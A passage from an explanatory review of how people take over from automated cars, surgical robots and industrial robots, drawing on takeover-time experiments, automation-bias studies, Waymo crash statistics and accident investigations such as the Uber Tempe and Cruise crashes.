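The buffer is the warning time that remains after the driver's first deliberate input. Among the recommendations that can be split into these two parts, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. So drivers need most of the warning time to complete a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, after they have begun to steer or brake. In one experiment that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit the researchers had set.

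Some researchers propose that the car should predict how long a particular driver will need to take over and adjust the warning time to match. A car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could request a takeover earlier than one whose driver is already watching the road. They also caution that if the warning comes too early, the driver may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm.

An adjustable warning works only if the car detects the problem early enough. If its sensors detect an obstacle 150 metres ahead at 110 kilometres per hour, the driver has 4.9 seconds, no matter how much time the software predicts they need. The car could gain time by slowing down, since covering 150 metres takes nine seconds at 60 kilometres per hour. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors over new kinds of warning signal, which they expect to make little difference to the average takeover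 time.

Some researchers are testing cars that let the driver sleep, which Regulation No. 157 doesn't allow. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car tilts the driver's seat back to 45 degrees for sleeping. When the driver has to take over, the car raises the seat and gives them 30 seconds to do so before it stops. A car going 110 kilometres per hour would travel more than 900 metres in that time.

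These times are a poor guide to how quickly a remote operator can respond. Someone who connects to a stopped robotaxi may never have seen the street before and has to work out the scene from camera images, whereas a driver in the seat has felt the car's speed and may have glanced at the traffic a minute ago. The remote operator usually has more time, though, because the car is often stationary when it signals for help. A useful experiment on remote operators would measure whether they understood the scene correctly as well as how quickly they responded.

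### Surgeons who judge a machine's suggestions

A surgeon who approves a robot's plan must recognise a bad cut to prevent it. Morais and colleagues (2026) tested how well surgeons do this in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons judged a mock AI's incision suggestions on 20 still frames from operations. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the experiment, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right.

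These percentages make it possible to work out roughly how many correct suggestions there were, on the assumption that a right decision means accepting a correct suggestion or rejecting a wrong one:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 123 | 37 |
| Wrong suggestions | 43 | 28 |

The total is 231 decisions, but 19 surgeons judging all 20 frames would make 380, so the summary's figures probably cover only some of the decisions. If the reconstruction is right, the surgeons would have been right 69% of the time by accepting every suggestion, slightly more often than they were using their own judgement. They rejected 28 wrong suggestions but also 37 correct ones.

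The surgeons' review can still be useful, because cutting in the wrong place can injure a patient, whereas a surgeon who rejects a good suggestion can still choose another good line. Similarly, a factory stop button can be worth having even when people often press it needlessly. But the surgeons were only moderately more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one, so their review is weak protection if it is the main safeguard.

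The 60.6% also isn't a direct measure of automation bias, because some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong line without any suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) isolates the effect of advice more clearly, because 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images once alone and once with AI support. Cases counted as automation bias only if wrong advice overturned a previously correct judgement, and the rate was 7%. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

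An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a far larger effect. The 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms for which the software always suggested the correct category, which gave them reason to trust it. It then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the next 40. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the suggestion was correct. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

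In both Dratsch's and Morais's experiments, about three in ten suggestions were wrong. A product that unreliable would be hard to sell, but experimenters need frequent errors to measure how people respond to them. If only 1% of suggestions had been wrong, 380 decisions would have included about four errors. Surgeons who had seen hundreds of good suggestions in a row might be less alert to a bad one, so in practice they could accept more than 60.6% of rare errors.

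A still frame also removes many of the ways a surgeon checks what they see. During an operation, they can move the camera, pull gently on the tissue, wait for a pulse to reveal an artery, or begin a cut and stop after a few millimetres. These options might help them catch errors they would miss in a photograph, but smoke, bleeding and fatigue could make errors harder to catch.

With a mock AI, the researchers decide what the errors look like. Real software may fail more obviously, or only on the unusual anatomy that also confuses the surgeon. Its accuracy can also depend on who uses it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-assisted ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators, and their decisions about biopsies didn't improve.

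Experiments with working surgical software have been more encouraging, at least for trainees. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainees with the software's guidance chose safer places to begin separating the gallbladder than trainees without it. Without guidance, trainees identified the gallbladder's surface correctly only 62% of the time, despite five or six years of postgraduate experience.

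The benefit for experts is less certain. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch videos of real injuries with or without coloured overlays. For one video, surgeons certified in laparoscopic skill recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers cautiously suggest that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons from their usual way of searching.

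All these experiments concern decisions made before or during a cut. None required a surgeon to take over from a robot partway through, and nobody intervened in the trials of SRT-H either. How quickly a surgeon could rescue a half-finished automated operation is still largely unknown.

### Whether people and machines do better together

A person and a machine together often fail to beat the better of the two alone, even though each can correct the other's mistakes. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but clearly different from zero.

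Adding the AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations of people and AI also did worse at choosing between options than at creating something, such as a text.

A person and software together can do worse than the software alone. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person could always tell which answer was right, they would reach 98%, because both are wrong in only 2% of cases. If the person picked between the two answers at random, they would be right 85% of the time, below the software's 90%. The benefit of combining them depends almost entirely on whether the person knows when to distrust the software, which Morais's surgeons found difficult.

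Pathologists in Aubreville's later study did better with AI than without it, which is consistent with the more favourable part of these findings. The study doesn't show whether the software alone would have done even better.

Most of these experiments involve advice on a screen. Surgical robots and assisted steering also provide steadiness and speed, which can help a person without requiring them to judge whether an answer is right. The WATER trial (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 181 men with enlarged prostates to AquaBeam, the waterjet robot, or to conventional resection with an instrument the surgeon moves by hand. After six months, symptoms had improved about equally in both groups. The robot removed the tissue in 4 minutes on average, compared with 27 by hand, but preparation took up most of the time saved, so the whole operation lasted 33 minutes instead of 36.

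The groups differed more in side effects. The complications counted in the trial's main safety measure affected 26% of men treated with AquaBeam and 42% of those who had conventional surgery. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after AquaBeam, compared with 36% after conventional surgery.

This trial is good evidence for the machine but weaker evidence for mixed control. AquaBeam cuts with water and the conventional instrument with electrical heat, so the tool may explain part of the difference. The trial had no group in which a surgeon aimed a waterjet by hand, and none in which software drew the map without a surgeon. The manufacturer also sponsored the trial. Still, the trial does show that a surgeon can plan the cutting and let the machine do it without making the outcome worse.

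*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) tested steering forces on 32 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove without help, with forces that began only when the car strayed half a metre from the centre of the lane, and with continuous forces. Every form of help prevented large errors, and continuous help kept the car closest to the centre. But when the help stopped without warning, people who had been getting it continuously showed brief after-effects in their steering, while those who had been helped only when they strayed did not.

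This result gives some support to both sides of Abbink and de Winter's argument. Drivers did better with shared control than alone, as Abbink would expect, but they had also begun to depend on it within a single session. The experiment didn't include a car that steered itself, which might have kept to the centre at least as well.

de Winter has also worked on reversing the usual roles, so that the person drives and the software acts as the backup. In a simulator experiment with 91 participants, some supervised an automated car. Others drove themselves while an eye tracker checked for distraction, and the software could take control when they looked away. The design deliberately doesn't announce when the backup is active, so that drivers won't come to rely on it. That could reduce overreliance, but it also means that the driver can't tell who is steering, which is how mode confusion starts.

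The most direct test in factories concerns scheduling. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which people assembled parts in teams with a robot. Either the person assigned all the tasks, the robot did, or the person chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. Teams were more efficient when the robot assigned some or all of the tasks, and people preferred to let it do so. When people assigned the tasks, they tended to give themselves too much of the work.

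The workers gave up control of the schedule, which a computer can calculate well, but still did the assembly. Most people would probably feel differently about giving up the work itself. Gombolay's group also found a drawback in later experiments, where people knew less about what their team was doing when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions. A worker would need that knowledge to reorganise the job after the robot breaks down.

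### What simulators and short trials leave out

Participants in takeover experiments usually know that something is going to happen. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request after every 30 to 45 seconds of automated driving, whereas a driver on the road might go for weeks without an unexpected one. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, and people responded about a second faster the second time. A car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 31 metres in a second. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), two of whom had helped to build up this research, questioned the whole method in a commentary titled *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*

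Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so drivers may feel less need to hurry and may take risks that they would avoid on a motorway. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite figures for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues. The manufacturers' figures may well come from test drivers, who are paid to expect trouble, so they don't show that ordinary drivers take over faster on the road than in simulators.

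The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. A participant who doesn't react before the simulated crash has no takeover time to record, so researchers exclude that person from the average. If nine drivers respond in three seconds and a tenth never responds, the average is still three seconds.

Months of uneventful use could change people in ways that a one-hour session can't show. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports on a study at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. Before then, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After three months of using the software on some days but not others, their rate on the days without it was 22.4%.

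The study compared two periods, so the software may not explain the whole drop. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said that they couldn't tell whether doctors saw less or had begun to examine patients differently. They also didn't check whether the effect wore off, and a change in the mix of patients complicated further follow-up. Detection improved on the days with the software, and Fortune (2025) quotes Romańczyk as saying that his team doesn't want people to stop using AI. But a takeover depends on how well people work unassisted, and the decline on unassisted days fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade when a machine does the work. If three months can affect a doctor who still works unaided every few days, a car owner who seldom drives could lose more skill.

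Rare failures are the hardest to study. If one driver in 1,000 fails to respond to a takeover request, an experiment with 26 drivers has less than a 3% chance of including such a driver. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need to see about 3,000 drivers take over without a failure. They could surprise each driver only once, and to test the effect of habit as well, they would need each driver to first spend months in a car that never needed them to take over.

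## Records of machines in use: crashes, injuries and interventions

Records from vehicle fleets, hospitals and factories are large enough to include the rare failures that experiments miss, and they cover people who were working or driving without a researcher watching. But regulators and manufacturers collect these records mainly to find defects, so most list crashes, injuries and broken parts, and very few include a count of overrides.

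### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but not how far their vehicles drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Crash rates can therefore be calculated from public data only for Waymo's cars.

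By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79–85% |
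| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77–85% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation that accounts for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. The figures include injuries to anyone involved in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, regardless of who was at fault. "Serious" means that the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

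The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, 56.7 million up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those that caused an injury were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (interval 76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

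IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in their preprint *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car that a person was driving, which left 736. They read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and 64 of those were driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

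Among two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found two in which a Waymo ran into the car ahead, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. In another 13, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. That rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval includes no difference. Waymo's software can control the car's distance from the vehicle ahead but has much less influence over how closely another driver follows.

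### One rate from the raw counts

The 68% figure comes from four numbers. Waymo's 64 crashes over 49.957 million miles make 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Other choices give very different results from the same records:

| Calculation | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
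| All 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| The 64 that someone might have reported to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| The same 64, divided only by miles with a passenger, if those were half the total | 2.56 | 4.06 | 37% lower |
| The same 64, with each human crash counted once instead of once per vehicle | 1.28 | About 2.3 | About 44% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares Waymo's crashes, including those that caused only scratches, with crashes that human drivers reported to the police. The last row is also unfair, because a crash involving two vehicles can be counted once or twice. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's records count its own vehicles, so the benchmark must also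 count vehicles.

The third row is harder to dismiss, although it assumes that Waymo's cars drive half their miles empty, and nobody outside Waymo knows the real share. Miles with and without a passenger both show how well the software drives. But an estimate of whether replacing private cars with robotaxis would reduce crashes has to include crashes on the way to pick up a passenger.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because there is nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. The share rose to 44% when the driverless car was carrying passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. But empty cars can't explain most of the difference in crash rates, because airbags open whether or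 not anyone is on board, and Waymo's airbag figures show as large a reduction as its injury figures.

In some cities, the choice of human benchmark matters even more than the treatment of empty cars. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes, which raises its figure by about half. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate in its own comparison and about 76% lower in Teoh and colleagues' comparison. For all crashes in the city, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%.

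### What critics dispute

Gizmodo notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research on the company's website, and that before November 2025 Waymo drove the vast majority of its miles in cities rather than on freeways. No Waymo employees wrote the IIHS study, which partly answers the first objection, but the study still relied on the company's mileage and crash descriptions. Both comparisons exclude freeway driving by humans as well as by Waymo, so they are fairer but don't show how the cars perform at 65 mph.

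Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatality rate compared with that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers in those cities had about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would be expected to have about one in Waymo's 50 million miles, and would have a one in three chance of having none. The absence of deaths in that study is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo's fatality rate is lower.

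Another dispute is over which human drivers robotaxis should be compared with. Researchers quoted by Gothamist compared Waymo with New York's professional for-hire drivers, whom they consider 14 times safer than typical drivers. They concluded that robotaxis had a higher rate of serious crashes, although Waymo's cars had been in only three nationwide. Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that conclusion. Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is reasonable if they would mostly replace those drivers. But three crashes are too few to support much of a conclusion, since chance could produce three if the long-run average were anywhere from about one to nine. Waymo's own 95% figure for serious injuries depends on a similarly small number.

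Companies also write the crash descriptions that outside researchers depend on. Jang found that in 237 of the 512 incidents where the federal form named a police agency, the description did not mention the police. Jang also had a language model decide from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of these.

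Jang's comparison does not require mileage data, so it can include every company, but it shows only which kinds of crash are common, not how often the cars crash. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, although the automated vehicle was more often the one that got hit. Jang attributes this to companies collecting cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight. A tow is therefore a weaker indicator of how hard the cars collided than it is for human drivers. It is also one of the few signs in the federal data that people had to retrieve a car that couldn't continue.

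### Cars that a driver supervises

None of these results applies to the Level 2 systems in privately owned cars. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising these systems can tire drivers and make them less attentive, and that many drivers trust the systems too much.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and similar features already prevented. However, the records show which cars had the system, but usually not whether it was on when the car crashed. A benefit on motorways could also be hard to detect among crashes on other roads.

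Cameras inside cars show more directly what drivers do. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less than they did after taking over. They looked down or at the centre of the dashboard more, and didn't compensate with longer glances ahead.

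Drivers seem to disengage more as they get used to driver assistance. In a 2020 IIHS study, volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for about a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel. The study was small, but it supports the concern that one-hour simulator sessions make drivers look more attentive than they are in regular use.

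Warnings can change how drivers behave without making them more attentive. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car gave them 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They learned to respond faster, so long lapses became rarer. But a driver can learn to nudge the wheel at each warning and then look away again, and researchers can't distinguish that driver from one who is watching the road just by counting warnings.

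### Disengagement reports

California, unusually, has collected counts of takeovers. For years it has required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to file an annual *disengagement report*. A disengagement counts if the technology failed, or if safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. The reports leave out some occasions when a driver switched the system off, such as at the end of a shift.

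Newspapers have often ranked the companies by dividing miles driven by disengagements. On that measure, Waymo's 21 disengagements in 2020 come to about one every 30,000 miles. The ranking is unreliable because each company decides which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt will have more disengagements than one that lets the car try to handle the situation. The rate also depends on where and when the cars drive. A car in a quiet suburb at noon should need less help than one running the same software in central San Francisco on a Saturday night.

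A company can also improve its ranking by testing on easier roads or by asking drivers to wait longer before taking over, so the ranking encourages both, even though waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. The reports cover only test driving, so they leave out a company's commercial driverless miles. They are more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies, provided the company keeps the same routes and instructions.

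Crash rates for test cars don't isolate the safety driver's contribution. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but that rate reflects the software and the safety driver together. Poor software with an alert driver could produce the same rate as good software with an inattentive one.

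### Surgical robots

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to it, while surgeons and patients may report voluntarily. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used language-processing software to analyse the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, they found 10,624 reports over about 1.75 million procedures, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. A report of a death doesn't prove that the robot caused it.

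The commonest specific malfunction was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient, in 14.7% of reports. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, and instruments that moved or switched on unintentionally for 8.6%. In 10.4% of the events, the team interrupted the operation. They might restart the robot, convert to another technique or postpone the operation, and some did more than one of these:

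| Response | Share of reports | Approximate number | Per 100,000 procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to another technique | 7.3% | 776 | 44 |
| Restarted the robot | 3.1% | 329 | 19 |
| Postponed the operation | 2.5% | 266 | 15 |

The two conversion rates differ by a factor of more than 160. The 7.3% rate covers only operations reported to the FDA, so it does not mean that a patient has a one in 14 chance of conversion.

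The other rate, 44 per 100,000, is instead misleadingly low. REAL, a Chinese trial in patients with rectal cancer, recorded every conversion to open surgery. Surgeons converted 1.7% of robotic operations, compared with 3.9% of conventional keyhole operations. In ROLARR, an earlier international trial, the figures were 8.1% and 12.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the lower of the two robotic rates is nearly 40 times the rate from the FDA reports.

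Rectal cancer surgery is difficult, so these patients aren't typical. The gap probably exists mainly because surgeons usually convert for bleeding, scar tissue or awkward anatomy, and if the robot worked properly, there is no device problem to report. Conversion, the most important takeover in robotic surgery, is therefore largely absent from the main US record of robot safety.

Injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 robotic procedures from 2007 to 2013. The rate was 106 in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most, and 233 in fields such as heart and head-and-neck surgery. Surgeons' having more practice with robots in gynaecology and urology may explain part of the difference, but heart patients are also at greater risk in any operation. The figures describe earlier robots and many surgeons who were new to them, so they are a poor guide to the risk today.

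More recent studies of the same database have the same weakness. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, 304 of 546 events were hardware failures during the operation. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, attributed 31 significant complications since 2014 to robotic staplers, but couldn't calculate a rate because they didn't know how often surgeons used the staplers.

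Hospitals that follow their own patients can calculate proper rates, but they also miss small events. *Intraoperative Adverse Events in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy (RAMIE)*, a study of robotic surgery on the gullet, notes that minor problems may go undocumented because they are brief and the team quickly resolves them. The hospital recorded its operations on video, so the researchers could examine in detail the events they did identify.

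### Industrial robots

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for keywords and found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78% (about 32 deaths), a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were maintaining a robot.

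This pattern fits how factories divide control, since maintenance brings a worker inside the fence and suspends some of the normal safeguards. If a robot then moves under its own power beside the worker, usually a remaining protection, such as the mode switch, has failed or someone has bypassed it.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers 77 robot accidents from OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Most of the injuries were not fatal. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. A fence does not protect someone in a mobile robot's path, so preventing these accidents depends more on the robot's own sensors.

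Both counts are incomplete. Employers must tell OSHA about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission, but the federal reports leave out many states that run their own workplace safety programmes. OSHA estimated in 2016 that employers might be failing to report half or more of severe injuries. Keyword searches also miss any description that calls the robot a "machine" or an "automated arm".

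The records don't show how long people spent near robots, so they can't provide a risk per hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that maintenance and set-up make up 5% of the hours people work around robots but half of the deaths. An hour of that work would then be 19 times as deadly as an hour of ordinary production. A factory that divided its injuries by all working hours would get a low average that hid the much higher risk to technicians.

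### Harm that an override prevented

Suppose workers press the stop button 1,000 times when a robot arm is about to hit someone, and the arm stops in time 990 times. The other ten people are injured, and their employers report five of the injuries. The injury database then contains five cases, and the arm failed to stop in time in all of them. The database omits the other five failures and all 990 successes, so a reader could easily conclude that the button hardly ever works.

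Robot controllers can log every stop, but a log doesn't show whether the arm would have hit anyone. A worker might have stopped it to pick up a dropped screw. Similarly, when a surgeon switches to open surgery before a small bleed becomes a large one, or remote staff help a robotaxi that is in trouble, the record doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The robotaxi companies have refused to disclose even how often remote staff help.

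Waymo has made one of the few attempts to estimate how many collisions human takeovers prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona with trained test drivers on board. The cars made contact with another vehicle, person or object 18 times. Waymo also simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had not intervened, and the simulations produced another 29 contacts. If they are right, the test drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%, and none of those 29 would appear in a crash database.

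A simulation has to assume how other road users would have reacted. Most of the contacts would have been minor. The test drivers were professionals whose only job was to watch the car, and someone who has owned a reliable car for a year would probably prevent a smaller share of contacts.

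## Accident investigations: where the takeover route failed

In Waymo's Arizona study, test drivers apparently prevented more contacts than they missed. Accident investigations cover cases in which a person didn't intervene, intervened too late or gave the machine a wrong answer. To bring a machine to safety, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, and have the authority to act, enough time and a safe state to aim for. In each of the six cases below, at least one of these was missing.

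The quality of the evidence varies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, has published a full report on only one of the six incidents, the Uber crash in Tempe. Cruise commissioned the main reports on its own crash, and most of the figures for the San Francisco power cut come from Waymo.

### A test driver who wasn't watching the road

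At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video of the employee. Smart Cities Dive reports when the software recognised the emergency. The distances below assume a steady 45 mph.

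| Time before impact | Event | Distance to Herzberg |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detected her | 113 m |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised that a collision was imminent | 24 m |
| About 1 s | The driver looked back at the road | 20 m |
| 0.02 s | The driver began to steer left | 0.4 m |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had tracked her the whole time but kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. The driver had been looking down towards her phone and, according to Fortune (2019), was watching a video on it.

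The takeover failed because the driver did not notice Herzberg in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A driver who saw Herzberg when the sensors detected her and took 2.72 seconds to react, the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection of experiments, would have had about 58 metres left to stop. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops a car from 45 mph in about 29 metres. But if the driver had braked that hard the moment she looked up, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph.

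In that last second, only the machine could have reacted fast enough, but Uber had prevented it from doing so. Its system didn't use emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver instead. By the same calculation, hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 18 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

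The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing causes were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, removing a second employee who might have seen Herzberg or at least noticed the driver's phone.

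After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking functions available while Uber's software was driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have been enough time to stop from 45 mph with moderate braking. But engineers who know every detail of a crash can fairly easily build software that avoids it, so the claim is weak evidence that the software would prevent a different crash.

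### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

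Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found three technical errors behind the car's second movement. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the lane. In this case, the manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition caused part of the injury. The car was already in the safest state available to it when it stopped, but it moved again because the software had misclassified the collision.

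A remote takeover would almost certainly not have helped. At 5 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than three seconds. In that time, a remote employee would have had to connect, realise from the camera images that someone was under the car, and send a stop command. A driver in the seat would have had a much better chance because they would have just seen the woman land in front of the car. Without a driver, the protection has to come from software that keeps the car still after a collision until it can rule out a trapped person. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023 to make its cars do this in similar crashes. This also means that some cars will block a lane after a harmless bump.

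Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. This failure makes the independence of later accounts important. Koopman (2024) published a separate analysis of the crash, but most of his references are to two reports that Cruise had commissioned: a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, much of it about who told what to whom, and a redacted version of Exponent's 86-page technical analysis. Bryant Walker Smith notes in a commentary for Stanford CIS that Quinn Emanuel also had GM as a client and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The GM connection and this omission matter more for judging Cruise's conduct than for reconstructing the car's movements, though the redactions limit how far outsiders can check the reconstruction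 too.

Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Too many requests at once

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, stopped Waymo cars waited for people who were too busy to answer. A filing by Waymo (2026) to the state commission that regulates its passenger service gives the sequence:

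| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Traffic lights began to fail; the cars treated dark signals as four-way stops without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began returning cars to depots because some of its own facilities had lost power |
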